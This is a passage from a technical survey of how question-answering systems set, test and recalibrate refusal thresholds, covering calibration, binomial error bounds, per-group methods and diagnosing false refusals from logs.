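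The paper doesn't give the regression's weights, so we don't know whether specificity raises or lowers the threshold. The regression predicts how bold a claim is, which suggests that specificity raises it, whereas the illustrative formula above lowers it. Both could be right, because the regression applies to claims and the formula applies to questions. A claim that a treatment causes a fivefold increase can be wrong in more ways than a claim that it causes some increase, but the details in a question assert nothing and help the search. An operator therefore can't assume that the sign from one setting holds in the other.

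The fitting is also a weak point. Mohole and colleagues trained the regression on people's ratings of 60 claims, but a language model supplies the ratings of specificity and testability when the system runs. If the model's ratings are higher than people's, every threshold shifts. The threshold also isn't calibrated to an error rate, because the regression was trained on opinions about boldness instead of how often claims turned out to be true.

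In one test, removing the varying threshold cut the system's macro F1, an average of its performance on valid and invalid claims, from 0.59 to 0.22. This is limited evidence for the formula, because whatever rule replaced the varying threshold was very poor. There were about 20 invalid claims for every valid one, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 0.49. A well-chosen single threshold might have recovered much of the loss.

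### One threshold for each type

*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse when their supplied passages are inadequate. The same model's results differed between subject areas. DeepSeek-R1's refusal accuracy ranged from 40.0% to 51.6%, and Nova-Premier's answer quality from 54.7% to 82.8%. Such differences are a reason to check the score's calibration in each subject before deciding whether to set separate thresholds.

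Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, vary thresholds by subject in their Adaptive Abstention System. It mainly refuses on safety grounds, so it addresses a different problem from missing evidence. Its rule is

τ = base + α × sensitivity of the subject − β × trust in the user

The adjustment is +0.15 for medicine, +0.12 for finance, +0.05 for education, −0.05 for casual conversation and −0.10 for creative writing. With a base of 0.80 for the safety check, the threshold is 0.95 for medicine and 0.70 for creative writing. Without the trust term, the rule is a list of five fixed thresholds, one for each domain. The trust term, which depends on the user's history, may make sense for deciding whether a request is malicious, but how well a passage supports an answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

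Sharma and colleagues report that varying the thresholds cut wrongful refusals from 15% to 2% in medicine and from 25% to 3% in creative writing. The comparison system used a threshold of 0.6 for every check, so the two systems differed in the general level of their thresholds as well as in whether the thresholds varied.

The medical result is also hard to reconcile with the published rule that the system refuses when the safety score is below the threshold. Under that rule, raising the medical threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 could only add refusals, unless the trust term cancelled the increase. The score may instead measure danger, as its use of harmful keywords suggests, with the system refusing above the threshold. In that case, 0.95 is more lenient than 0.70, and medicine gets the most lenient treatment. Anyone building such a rule can catch this kind of mix-up by testing the rule on a few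 cases where the right decision is obvious.

Another risk is setting each question type's threshold by how high its scores usually run. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025), which generated question-and-answer pairs for a dataset, used the scores in its own experiments to set cut-offs of at least 9 out of 10 on every quality measure for "local" questions but only 7 for questions that spanned industries. Labels are needed to tell whether the lower scores reflect a harsh scorer, in which case the looser cut-off is a fair correction, or worse pairs, in which case it lets more bad ones through.

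#### Jumps at the boundaries

Dividing a continuous complexity estimate into types also makes the threshold jump at each boundary. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 for questions with complexity below 0.5 and 0.72 for the rest. A question that scores 0.65 is answered if its complexity is 0.49 and refused if it is 0.51, so a user could reverse the decision by adding a harmless clause. Misclassifying a question can also reverse the decision, and the complexity classifier in *Adaptive-RAG* chose the right category only about half the time.

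An operator can smooth the jump by using the classifier's estimated probability *h* that the question is hard:

τ = 0.60 × (1 − *h*) + 0.72 × *h*

The threshold is 0.659 at *h* = 0.49 and 0.661 at *h* = 0.51. Real categories such as tax and pensions have fewer borderline cases and may not need this.

Rare question types have too few labels for a reliable separate threshold. A simple solution is to average the type's threshold with the overall one, weighting the type's by its number of labelled questions. For example, a type might have 50 labelled questions and an estimated threshold of 0.80, while the overall threshold is 0.65. If the operator gives the overall threshold the weight of 100 questions, the result is (50 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.65) / 150 = 0.70. The operator can choose the overall threshold's weight by trying several values on held-out questions.

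### A trained model with a single cut

The Retrieval Confidence Score from *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* is a model of this kind for predicting search success. Pu (2026), in *BeliefRAG*, goes a step further and predicts whether the model will answer correctly from its current passages. Pu published the weights, so the thresholds they imply can be worked out. Leaving out one negligible term, the system is ready to answer when

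0.65 + 0.53 × support − 0.54 × gap − 0.48 × uncertainty + 0.08 × relevance + 0.06 × novelty ≥ 0

where gap is the estimated share of the required facts that the passages don't support, and novelty is how much the latest search added. This is the same as a cut of 0.50 on the predicted probability. With relevance at 0.3 and novelty at 0.5, it rearranges to

support ≥ 1.02 × gap + 0.90 × uncertainty − 1.33

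When the gap is 0.6 and uncertainty 0.9, the threshold on support is only about 0.1. When both are 1, it is about 0.6.

These thresholds are low because Pu's training labels counted any correct answer as a success, even if part of it came from the model's memory. One published question was which English group a drummer signed by the record label Private Music had belonged to. The retained passages named Ringo Starr, but none linked him to the Beatles. With support at 0.30 and a gap of 0.60, the system answered "The Beatles", which was correct but not supported by its passages. An operator who allows only the passages as a source would have to label that draft a failure before fitting the weights.

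The labelled questions also limit what a model can learn. The weight on conflict between passages was zero because the training questions contained almost no conflicting passages. Pu handles conflict with a separate cut-off.

Calibration made the scores more comparable between datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest median score on six question sets shrank from 0.352 to 0.048, although Pu had fitted the model on only one of them. Part of this reduction comes from the model's small weights, which keep the predicted probability between about 0.41 and 0.79 whatever the evidence. An operator whose cost rule set the threshold at 0.8 would therefore refuse every question. Comparable scores can also still be less useful on some sources. The AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.651 when the passages came from web pages instead of Wikipedia.

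In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B draft answers to trivia questions without retrieval, then trained a second copy to judge from each question and draft whether the draft was right. They compared this selector with the original model's confidence, calibrated on the same 500 questions. The table shows results on 2,000 test questions.

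| Required probability | Score | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Original confidence | 40% | 23.0% |
| 0.65 | Trained selector | 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | Original confidence | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Trained selector | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the original confidence score released two answers out of 2,000. The score was poor at separating right drafts from wrong ones, so after calibration it almost never reached a high threshold. The selector could pick out a group of drafts of which nearly 90% were right.

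The extra training labels alone don't explain the gain, because the results barely changed when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labelled drafts only to recalibrate the original confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that passing every score through the same rising curve leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so at any given coverage the system gives the same answers. To do better, the system has to reorder the drafts using information that the original score lacks. A threshold that varies with difficulty reorders them, so it can improve on ordinary recalibration.

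Rabanser and Papernot's work, mostly on image classifiers, also suggests a way to test whether varying the threshold is worthwhile. An operator can train a second model on all the available features to predict which drafts are wrong. If it predicts errors on new questions no better than the existing score does, varying the threshold by those features would do little to improve results.

Flexible models can still fail on new material. On Natural Questions, the selector trained on trivia answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those wrong. It beat the original confidence score on average, but refusing every question would have scored better under the penalties Terven and colleagues used.

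### Fitting the weights to labelled data

For an operator with three or four estimates and a few hundred labelled questions, logistic regression is a sensible place to start. The operator runs the system with refusals turned off and records the support score, the estimates, and whether each draft was correct and backed by the permitted source. The regression then predicts success from all of them. Suppose it finds, again with invented numbers, that

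log-odds of success = −4.61 + 10 × *s* − 1.5 × ambiguity − 1.5 × complexity + 1.0 × specificity

With *c* = 4 and *r* = 0, the cost rule requires a success probability of 0.8, or log-odds of 1.39. Solving for *s* gives the earlier illustrative formula, with the same base of 0.60 and the same weights. Each threshold is now the score at which the chance of success reaches 80%. At a score of 0.62, the birth-year question has an 88% chance of success, the Best Picture question 73% and the vague question 46%. If the penalty for a wrong answer drops to *c* = 2, the required probability falls to 0.67. The base then falls to 0.53 and the weights stay the same. This lowers the threshold for the Best Picture question to 0.59, so the system answers it.

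The regression also accounts for double counting, because it estimates the effect of complexity among questions with the same support score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a similar regression to predict refusal from both confidence and question difficulty, which separates their effects. It measures difficulty by the model's average accuracy over repeated runs, which requires knowing the right answers. An operator has to fit the weights to the same rough estimates that the live system will use. The regression then automatically gives noisy estimates smaller weights, whereas weights fitted to careful human ratings would be too large for the live estimates.

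Fitting the regression with the support score alone first provides a baseline. If adding the estimates doesn't improve predictions on held-out questions, a single threshold is simpler and probably just as good. If the score is much less informative on complex questions, adding a term for *s* multiplied by complexity can reduce the score's weight for those questions.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per fitted parameter. The regression above has five parameters, so it needs at least 50 failures, or at least 250 labelled questions if the system fails on 20% of them. With fewer questions, penalizing large weights and dropping the least important estimates both help.

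### Learning to refuse as one action among several

A system can also learn the decision directly, with refusal as one of its actions. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small model to choose among five actions for each question. Three actions retrieved 2, 5 or 10 passages and told the language model to answer only from them. The fourth retrieved 5 passages without that restriction, and the fifth refused before any search. The reward combined accuracy, computation used, unsupported answers and appropriate refusals.

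When the reward put more weight on cost, the trained model refused about 95% of 200 test questions and answered 1.5% correctly. A fixed policy of always retrieving two passages answered 25% correctly. Nunepalli attributes the collapse to a reward that made refusing too attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because under that same reward the trained model averaged −0.36, much lower than the fixed policy's −0.02.

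With a reward that put more weight on quality, the trained model answered 27.5% of the 200 questions correctly but used about 50% more text than always retrieving two passages. It answered only five more questions correctly than that baseline, which is too small a difference to rely on.

Another approach trains the language model itself to answer or say that it doesn't know. *CalibraRL* (2026) does this for questions with supplied documents, and aims to discourage both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. Terven and colleagues tried four versions of such training without documents, and none of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement. They point out that the training compares each sampled response with the others for the same question, so the model can learn from a higher penalty for errors only when some samples refuse and others answer. If every sample is an answer, raising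 the penalty lowers all the rewards by the same amount under the scoring rule they used, and the comparison cancels out the change.

Learned refusal is also harder to adjust than a threshold. If users complain about false refusals, an operator using a support score can lower the threshold the same day, while an operator using a trained policy may have to change the reward and retrain. Before accepting this drawback, the operator should at least check that the policy beats the best single action applied to every question.

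## Testing whether the threshold keeps its error target

A common way to set a threshold is to try several values on labelled questions and keep the lowest one that meets the error target. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* tested how often such a threshold still meets the target on new questions. The study pooled 1,000 questions from MuSiQue and split them randomly in half 2,000 times. Each time, it fitted the Retrieval Confidence Score and chose a threshold on one half, then measured the error rate among answers on the other.

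In this test, an error means that the system failed to retrieve at least one passage the question needs, not that it gave a wrong answer. Without refusals, the error rate was 40.7%. The table compares the simple rule with a stricter method called selection with guaranteed risk, which was set to exceed the error target at most 10% of the time.

| Error target | Simple rule: missed target | Simple rule: coverage | Guaranteed risk: missed target | Guaranteed risk: coverage | Guaranteed risk: refused everything |
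|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.1% | 79.5% | 6.3% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
| 15% | 67.3% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 93.3% |

The simple rule missed its target in more than half of the splits, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30–46% of them. Even a threshold whose true error rate was exactly on target would miss about half the time by chance. The simple rule does worse than that because it checks many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that meets the target on the tuning half, which favours thresholds whose error rate there was low by chance.

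Raising the threshold slightly doesn't reliably fix this, because the error rate among answers can rise with the threshold. If a system gives ten answers and two are wrong, the error rate is 20%. If the system then withholds one of the right answers because the threshold is higher, the rate becomes two in nine, or 22%. On the study's original test questions, the error rate rose at 19 of 100 threshold steps on MuSiQue and at 51 of 100 on 2Wiki.

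Selection with guaranteed risk met its guarantee, but at the 30% target it answered 64% of questions instead of 80%. At the 20% target, it usually found no threshold it could certify and refused everything. Its low miss rate at strict targets can be misleading. At 15%, it certified a threshold in only 6.7% of splits and missed the target in 3.9% of splits, so more than half of the certified thresholds failed on the other half of the split. The guarantee permits this because it limits how often the whole procedure ends in a miss, and refusing everything never counts as a miss. If a threshold unexpectedly passes at a very strict target, the operator should test it again on fresh questions.

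### The exact binomial bound

Suppose an operator has fixed a threshold and graded *m* answers that the system gave at that threshold, of which *k* were wrong. The true error rate could be higher than *k*/*m*, because the sample might have been a lucky one. The exact binomial bound, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used for selection with guaranteed risk, is the value of *b* that solves

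sum from *j* = 0 to *k* of C(*m*, *j*) × *b*ʲ × (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = δ

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of *m*. The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. The allowance δ is the risk of a false certificate that the operator will accept, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. If *b* is at or below the target, the threshold passes.

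For example, suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 5 or fewer errors would be 5.8%. That is above the 5% cutoff, so the threshold narrowly fails, even though the observed error rate is half the target. It would pass with 5 errors in 103 answers.

When there are no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = δ. At a true error rate of 10%, the chance of 28 right answers in a row is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 is 4.7%. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 29 answered questions.

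If an operator makes separate promises for five question types, each with a 5% risk of a false certificate, the risk that at least one certificate is false could be as high as 25%. A Bonferroni correction keeps the total at 5% or less by dividing the allowance equally, so that each type gets δ = 0.01. This raises the minimum from 29 to 44.

| Errors seen | Answers needed for one promise | Answers needed for each of five types |
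|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 | 46 | 64 |
| 2 | 61 | 81 |
| 5 | 103 | 127 |

These numbers count only answered questions, so the operator has to label more than that because the system refuses some. Suppose that questions about one region's rules make up 2% of traffic and that the system answers half of them. Getting 44 answers takes 88 labelled questions of that type. Finding those 88 by sampling at random from all traffic would mean labelling about 4,400 questions. Picking out that type first and drawing 88 at random from within it requires much less labelling.

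Even then, a question type with a true error rate of 5%, comfortably within the target, would probably fail, because the chance of 44 answers without an error is only about 10%. The operator would need roughly 300 labeled answers for an 80% chance of certifying it. With fewer labeled answers, the system may have to refuse every question of that type, even though the corpus has good evidence. The operator can avoid this by merging similar types, accepting a looser target, or guaranteeing the target only for all questions together.

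### Choosing a threshold and testing it

The bound is valid if the operator fixed the threshold without looking at the labels used to test it. Trying many thresholds on the same labels makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so selection with guaranteed risk limits the number of tries and divides the allowed probability that a bound fails among them. It sorts the labelled questions by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the bound there meets the target, it tries a lower threshold, and if not, a higher one. With 500 questions, this halving search takes nine steps, so an overall allowance of 0.10 becomes about 0.011 per step.

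This explains why the 20% target was so hard to certify in the re-split experiment. If the system answers 250 of 500 questions, the bound allows at most 35 errors, or 14%, but the error rate at that coverage was 20.6% in the study's main test. At the 30% target with 320 answers, the bound allows an observed error rate of about 24%, which the system could achieve using the score.

The method works much better with more labels and a more accurate system. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to an image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time before any refusals, using about 5,000 labelled images. With a 1% error target and a 0.001 allowance for missing it, the classifier labelled 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Few operators of a question-answering system will have 5,000 graded answers, though.

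Another option, fixed-sequence testing, orders the thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full allowance until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. The allowance doesn't need dividing because the procedure stops at the first failure. In the re-split experiment, a version of this kept more coverage at the 25% and 30% targets (49% and 71%), but its error rate exceeded those targets in 13–21% of splits, and by more than 2 points in 7–9%. The study attributes the excess to chance variation in the half used for checking. Fitting the score on the same half used to choose the threshold may also have contributed, since both guarantees strictly require separate data for each step.

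The simplest approach is probably to choose a threshold by any method on one set of labelled questions and then test that one threshold on another set. The operator can use the full allowance and needs no special search. But if the test fails, the operator has no certified threshold and has used up the test set.

A threshold that varies with difficulty is equivalent to a single cut on an adjusted score, so the operator can fit the adjustment formula, however elaborate, on one set of questions and test the cut on another. Testing an overall error target then takes no more labels than it would for a single threshold. The operator needs extra labels only to fit the formula and to test any separate error targets for particular question types.

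Test questions must stay out of the tuning. In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used trial and error to train a policy that chooses thresholds for multiple-choice questions, and they calculated its reward on the test set. Their report that the method met its 90% target is therefore no evidence that it would do so on new questions. The target was also lenient, because it counted refusals that avoided a wrong guess as successes. Each threshold is a percentile of scores across the whole calibration set, so it doesn't change from question to question, although the paper presents the thresholds as adapting to the complexity of the task.

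### Separate promises for each question type

HG-CRC, the method from Salem and colleagues that caps the error rate in each group, applies the binomial bound to a whole tree of question types. They tested it on multiple-choice questions without retrieval, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and the probability of the chosen option as the score. The method works as follows:

1. Arrange the questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below that, and easy, medium and hard questions within each subject.
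2. Divide the allowance equally among the groups in the tree. With five groups and δ = 0.05, each gets 0.01.
3. Starting with the smallest groups, try 100 thresholds in each and keep the one that answers the most questions while its bound stays within the target.
4. Set the threshold for each larger group using only the questions that the smaller groups left unanswered.
5. When a new question arrives, compare its score with the threshold of its smallest group. If it fails, try the next larger group, and refuse if it fails them all.

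Falling back to larger groups can keep a rare question type with too few labels from losing all its answers. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions. But with five groups, certifying a 10% error target takes at least 44 answers, so a group with 30 to 43 questions can never pass and only uses up part of the allowance.

The table gives their results on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with an error target of 10%. The last column in each half shows the share of 500 random splits in which the error rate exceeded the target.

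| Model | Single threshold: coverage | Error rate | Missed target | HG-CRC: coverage | Error rate | Missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

HG-CRC rarely missed the error target, but it was far stricter than the target required. With Qwen3-4B, it gave about 47 right answers per 100 questions instead of 79, and about 1 wrong answer instead of 6. It therefore lost more than six right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. Under the cost rule, with no penalty for refusing, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

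Most of the 37-point loss in coverage came from step 4. The questions left over from the smaller groups are harder, so the larger groups need stricter thresholds. Dividing the allowance accounted for the other loss, about 11 points.

The single threshold should have missed its target in at most 5% of splits, but it missed in 9–11%. Salem and colleagues say the small calibration set made the bound loose, but a loose bound should lead to fewer misses. More likely, the excess arose because they tried 100 thresholds without dividing the 5% allowance for misses among them. Chance variation in the test half would also add some misses. HG-CRC has the same problem, because it divides the allowance between groups but not among the thresholds it tries within each group. Its strictness probably hid the problem in this test.

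#### When the mix of questions changes

Salem and colleagues base their main argument for separate thresholds on a test in which the mix of questions changed. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. A single threshold exceeded the 10% error target in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B, while separate thresholds for each difficulty level never exceeded it.

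The single threshold missed its target in 47% of trials, but its average error rate was 9.9%, so the rate varied around the target rather than far above it. The difficulty groups are also a problem, because Salem and colleagues defined them by the model's confidence, which is the score that the threshold applies to. Adding hard questions therefore meant adding questions with low confidence, which directly strains a confidence threshold.

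When difficulty was defined by another model's score as a check, the single threshold still missed its error target in 31–39% of trials, compared with 2–7% for separate thresholds. A change in the mix of question difficulty is therefore a real risk, even if 47% overstates it for Qwen3-4B.

Salem and colleagues also found that a single threshold protected the worst-served difficulty group about as well as HG-CRC when it was strict enough to answer the same share of questions, which undermines the case for separate thresholds. With Qwen3-4B, that group exceeded the target in 1.0% of trials under either method. The only clear difference was with Gemma-3-4B after the change of mix, where the group exceeded the target in 8.6% of trials under the single threshold and 5.4% under HG-CRC. Most of HG-CRC's protection therefore came from answering fewer questions. This is expected when the difficulty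 groups are just ranges of the score, because setting thresholds within those ranges is close to setting one stricter threshold. However, HG-CRC finds a safe level of coverage automatically, while the single threshold had to copy that level from HG-CRC.

Their comparison between a single threshold and a simpler method with one threshold per subject is also uninformative. Their copy of ARC Challenge has only one subject, science, so the two methods are the same calculation and had to give identical results. They nevertheless concluded from those results that separate thresholds add nothing when the mix stays the same. MMLU-Pro, their other test set, has many subjects, but the models got so many of its questions wrong that they could answer almost none within the error target. Whether one threshold per subject helps therefore remains an open question, and most operators would want to use that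 version.

### Why no method can promise this for every question

Users would like a guarantee about their own question, not about an average over many. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

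Exact guarantees for every individual case are impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs of this for methods that predict a number, such as a drop in blood pressure, by giving a range. If the range must contain the true value with 95% probability for each possible patient, whatever the data are like, its expected width is infinite for almost every patient. This is because any given case could be a sudden exception, and the calibration data almost certainly contain no identical case. A refusal rule has the same problem. Past questions can show how often answers to similar questions are right, but concluding anything about a new question requires assuming that it behaves like them.

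Barber and colleagues also showed that promising the same accuracy for every sufficiently large group is hardly any easier. Suppose the operator wants at most 10% errors in any group that makes up at least 5% of answers, without specifying the groups in advance. Keeping the overall error rate at 10% × 5% = 0.5% is enough, because even a group with all the errors would stay within 10%. For prediction ranges, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this crude approach. Certifying a 0.5% error rate at 95% confidence would take at least 598 answers with no errors.

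The practical way around this is to name the groups in advance or define which questions count as similar. HG-CRC names the groups in advance. The two methods below take the same or a similar approach, but neither guarantees an error rate for single answers.

#### CFC's threshold for each question

CFC, from Ye and colleagues, sets a continuous threshold based on a question's features. A language model writes several candidate answers, and a separate verifier scores each one, with lower scores being better. The system shows the user every candidate that passes the threshold, and CFC guarantees that this list contains at least one right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

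To set the threshold, CFC first finds the score of the best correct candidate for each calibration question. It then uses quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average. For a 90% target, the regression penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of the scores fall below. The regression's features can include the average verifier score of the question's candidates and the square of that average. A final adjustment includes the new question in the regression, which makes the guarantee exact for limited data.

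The guarantee holds on average over all questions, and for any weighted average whose weights are a linear combination of the chosen features. If one feature marks tax questions, for instance, the guarantee holds for tax questions as a group, but not for each one individually. It also doesn't cover groups that the features can't describe.

CFC's target applies to lists of answers, so it loosens the threshold for hard questions, whereas an error cap usually tightens it. In a simulation with a 90% target, a single threshold put a right answer in the list for only 57.4% of questions in the worst of ten difficulty groups. CFC raised this to 88.7%, with slightly shorter lists on average.

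Results on real questions were more mixed. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the main version of CFC reached only 76.2%, and in the worse of two groups it did no better than a single threshold. This version shortens its list of answers after applying the threshold, which can remove the right answer. A version that kept the full list reached 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse group, compared with 65.1% for a single threshold.

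CFC's guarantee doesn't suit a system that gives one answer or refuses. Under CFC, a list of four candidates counts as a success if one is right, but a user who sees only one of the four may well get a wrong answer. Using CFC's looser thresholds in a single-answer system would probably raise the error rate on hard questions.

#### MACI's threshold for each group

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies separate thresholds to the claims within a long answer. Its method, MACI, removes doubtful claims, aiming for a chosen share of answers in each group, such as 80%, to contain no false claims. On medical questions, an earlier method with a single threshold achieved this for 84% of answers at low risk of false claims but only 73% of those at high risk. MACI achieved it for 79–80% of answers in all three risk groups. MACI also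 kept far more claims, though much of that gain may come from its better score, which combines ratings from three language models.

MACI's guarantee is weaker than the binomial bound in that it holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, not with 95% confidence for the one actually drawn. This allows MACI to work with very few labels, but the result can then be well off target. With 20 calibration answers in a group and an 80% target, the actual share of answers without false claims would typically fall between 73% and 89%. An operator who has promised users a particular figure needs the binomial bound or a large calibration group.

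### Testing two thresholds together

Some refusal rules have two thresholds, such as one for confidence and one for the sufficiency of the passages. Testing every pair on a grid would divide the allowance into very small parts. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a less wasteful method for one kind of two-threshold system. The system first tries to answer from memory, retrieves passages if its confidence is too low, and refuses if it is still not confident enough.

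BalanceRAG uses part of the calibration data to find a promising pair of thresholds and gives that pair the whole allowance. It then tests the pair on the rest of the data with an exact binomial test. If the pair passes, its allowance moves to the neighbouring pairs that are slightly more permissive, and so on across the grid. BalanceRAG uses the passing pair that answers the most questions.

On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B and a 15% error target, this kept 2,073 right answers, compared with 1,876 for a system that always retrieved and 1,371 for one that never did. On SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, always retrieving usually kept as many right answers or slightly more, so the gain depends on how much the model already knows. An operator who permits only answers from the passages can't use the memory step. Jia and colleagues also graded answers by their similarity to a reference answer, not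 by whether the passages supported them. The testing procedure would work just as well for a confidence threshold paired with a sufficiency threshold, provided the operator checks that the passages support the answers.

### When to recalibrate

All these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and that the system stays the same. Jia and colleagues list changes in the questions, the corpus or the model as reasons to update the thresholds. Changes to the prompt belong on that list too.

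Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then changed the prompt but kept the threshold. With more formal wording, the error rate was 7.8%, within the 10% target. With a request to reason step by step, it rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. It would be hard to guess in advance which edit was harmless, so it is safest to recalibrate after any change to the prompt.

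If only the proportions of known question types change, a separate threshold for each type can keep its error rate within target. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones can also help, and it requires new questions but no new labels. Noh and colleagues tested this reweighting by calibrating MACI on easier questions and applying it to harder ones. With an 80% target, the share of answers free of false claims fell to 65–77%, depending on the group. Reweighting moved it to 75–84%, though one of the three groups got slightly worse. Reweighting can't fix a change in what the scores mean, such as the one caused by the step-by-step prompt.

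**A changed corpus.** HG-CRC and MACI don't use retrieval, so their tests offer no direct evidence about new documents, but adding documents might cause errors. If a company adds this year's manual and leaves last year's in place, many questions will have two nearly identical top passages. A score based on the gap between passages would drop, causing false refusals, while an entailment check could give the highest score to an answer from the outdated manual. The operator should also review the labels, since a question that was unanswerable in the old corpus may be answerable in the new one.

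When questions become easier, an old threshold can cause false refusals without raising the error rate. Salem and colleagues took a threshold set for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro and applied it to the easier ARC questions. Coverage was 28.8%, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on ARC itself. The system was refusing more than half of the questions it could have answered safely, and someone who monitored only the error rate would not have noticed.

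The same experiment also varied the number of new labels used for recalibration. With 25 labelled ARC questions, no threshold passed the test, which needs at least 29. Coverage was 27.7% with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100 and 68.2% with 250. Doubling to 500 raised it only to 70.4%. A couple of hundred labels may therefore be enough to set one overall threshold, at least where the model is as accurate as it was here (about 82% before refusals).

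Careless labeling can undo the benefit of calibration. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, coverage with a single threshold on Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Most answers were right, so most flips turned right answers into apparent errors, which raised the threshold. If graders instead accepted unsupported answers, the bound would certify a threshold that is too low.

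Between changes, an operator can grade a random sample of recent answers. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 100 will contain 16 or more errors only about 4% of the time, so 16 would be a reasonable trigger for recalibrating. Weekly samples would then produce about two false alarms a year. Coverage is easier to monitor because it needs no labels, and a sudden rise or fall is often the earliest sign that the questions or documents have changed.

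## False refusals: causes, cost and alternatives to refusing

A fall in coverage shows that a system is refusing more questions, but it doesn't show why or how many of the refusals are false. The system may have failed to retrieve the right passage, scored good evidence too low, applied too strict a threshold, or used a model that refuses too readily. Lowering the threshold is the right fix only when the threshold is too strict.

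### Finding the cause in the logs

To tell these causes apart, an operator needs a log of some refused questions whose answers are known to be in the corpus. For each question, the log should include the ranked passages, the passages the model received, the support score, the threshold, and whether the question was refused by the model or by the gate, which compares the score with the threshold. If the gate stopped a question before the model wrote a draft, the operator can rerun the question with the gate off.

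| What the log shows | Cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The needed passage is in the corpus, but the model didn't receive it | The search missed it | A better search, or another search |
| The draft was right and supported but scored below the threshold, as did many wrong drafts | The score doesn't recognise the evidence | A better score, or a correction for that type of question |
| The draft was right and supported but scored below the threshold, and most drafts with similar scores were also right | The threshold is too strict | A lower threshold |
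| The score cleared the threshold, but the model declined to answer | The model refuses too readily | A different prompt or model |

One refused question isn't enough to tell whether the score or the threshold is at fault. Suppose the correct draft "1969" scores 0.55 and the threshold is 0.60. If 90% of drafts scoring about 0.55 are correct and the operator requires 80% accuracy, the threshold is too strict. If only 40% are correct, lowering the threshold would release three wrong answers for every two correct ones, so the operator should improve the score instead. A refusal isn't false if the model had the right passage but its draft was wrong.

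Search failures can be common. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran a keyword search over 21 million Wikipedia passages while building a test set. The top 20 results included no labelled passage containing the answer for 42% of the Natural Questions items and 44% of the HotpotQA items that reached this stage.

Recording gate and model refusals separately makes it easier to see what a change to the system did. Mohammadian and Nemati, in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, counted them separately for a small system that answers questions from the seven Harry Potter books. Of 100 questions about the books, the gate stopped 18. Of the rest, a model with 0.5 billion parameters refused 1, and one with 1.5 billion refused 16. A combined count would have shown refusals rising from 19 to 34, but not that the larger model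 caused the increase.

Neither count shows how many refusals were false. The smaller model attempted 81 of the 100 questions, and human graders judged only 17 of its answers correct. If the questions stopped by the gate were about as hard as the rest, roughly 4 of those 18 refusals were false.

The same study shows why the log should also record the version of the index. An early version of the system accepted 96% of the questions about the books. The gate behaved differently in the next version, although the recorded changes affected only how the model wrote its answers. Mohammadian and Nemati couldn't find the cause, but suggest that the index may have changed without anyone recording it.

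### Models that refuse too readily

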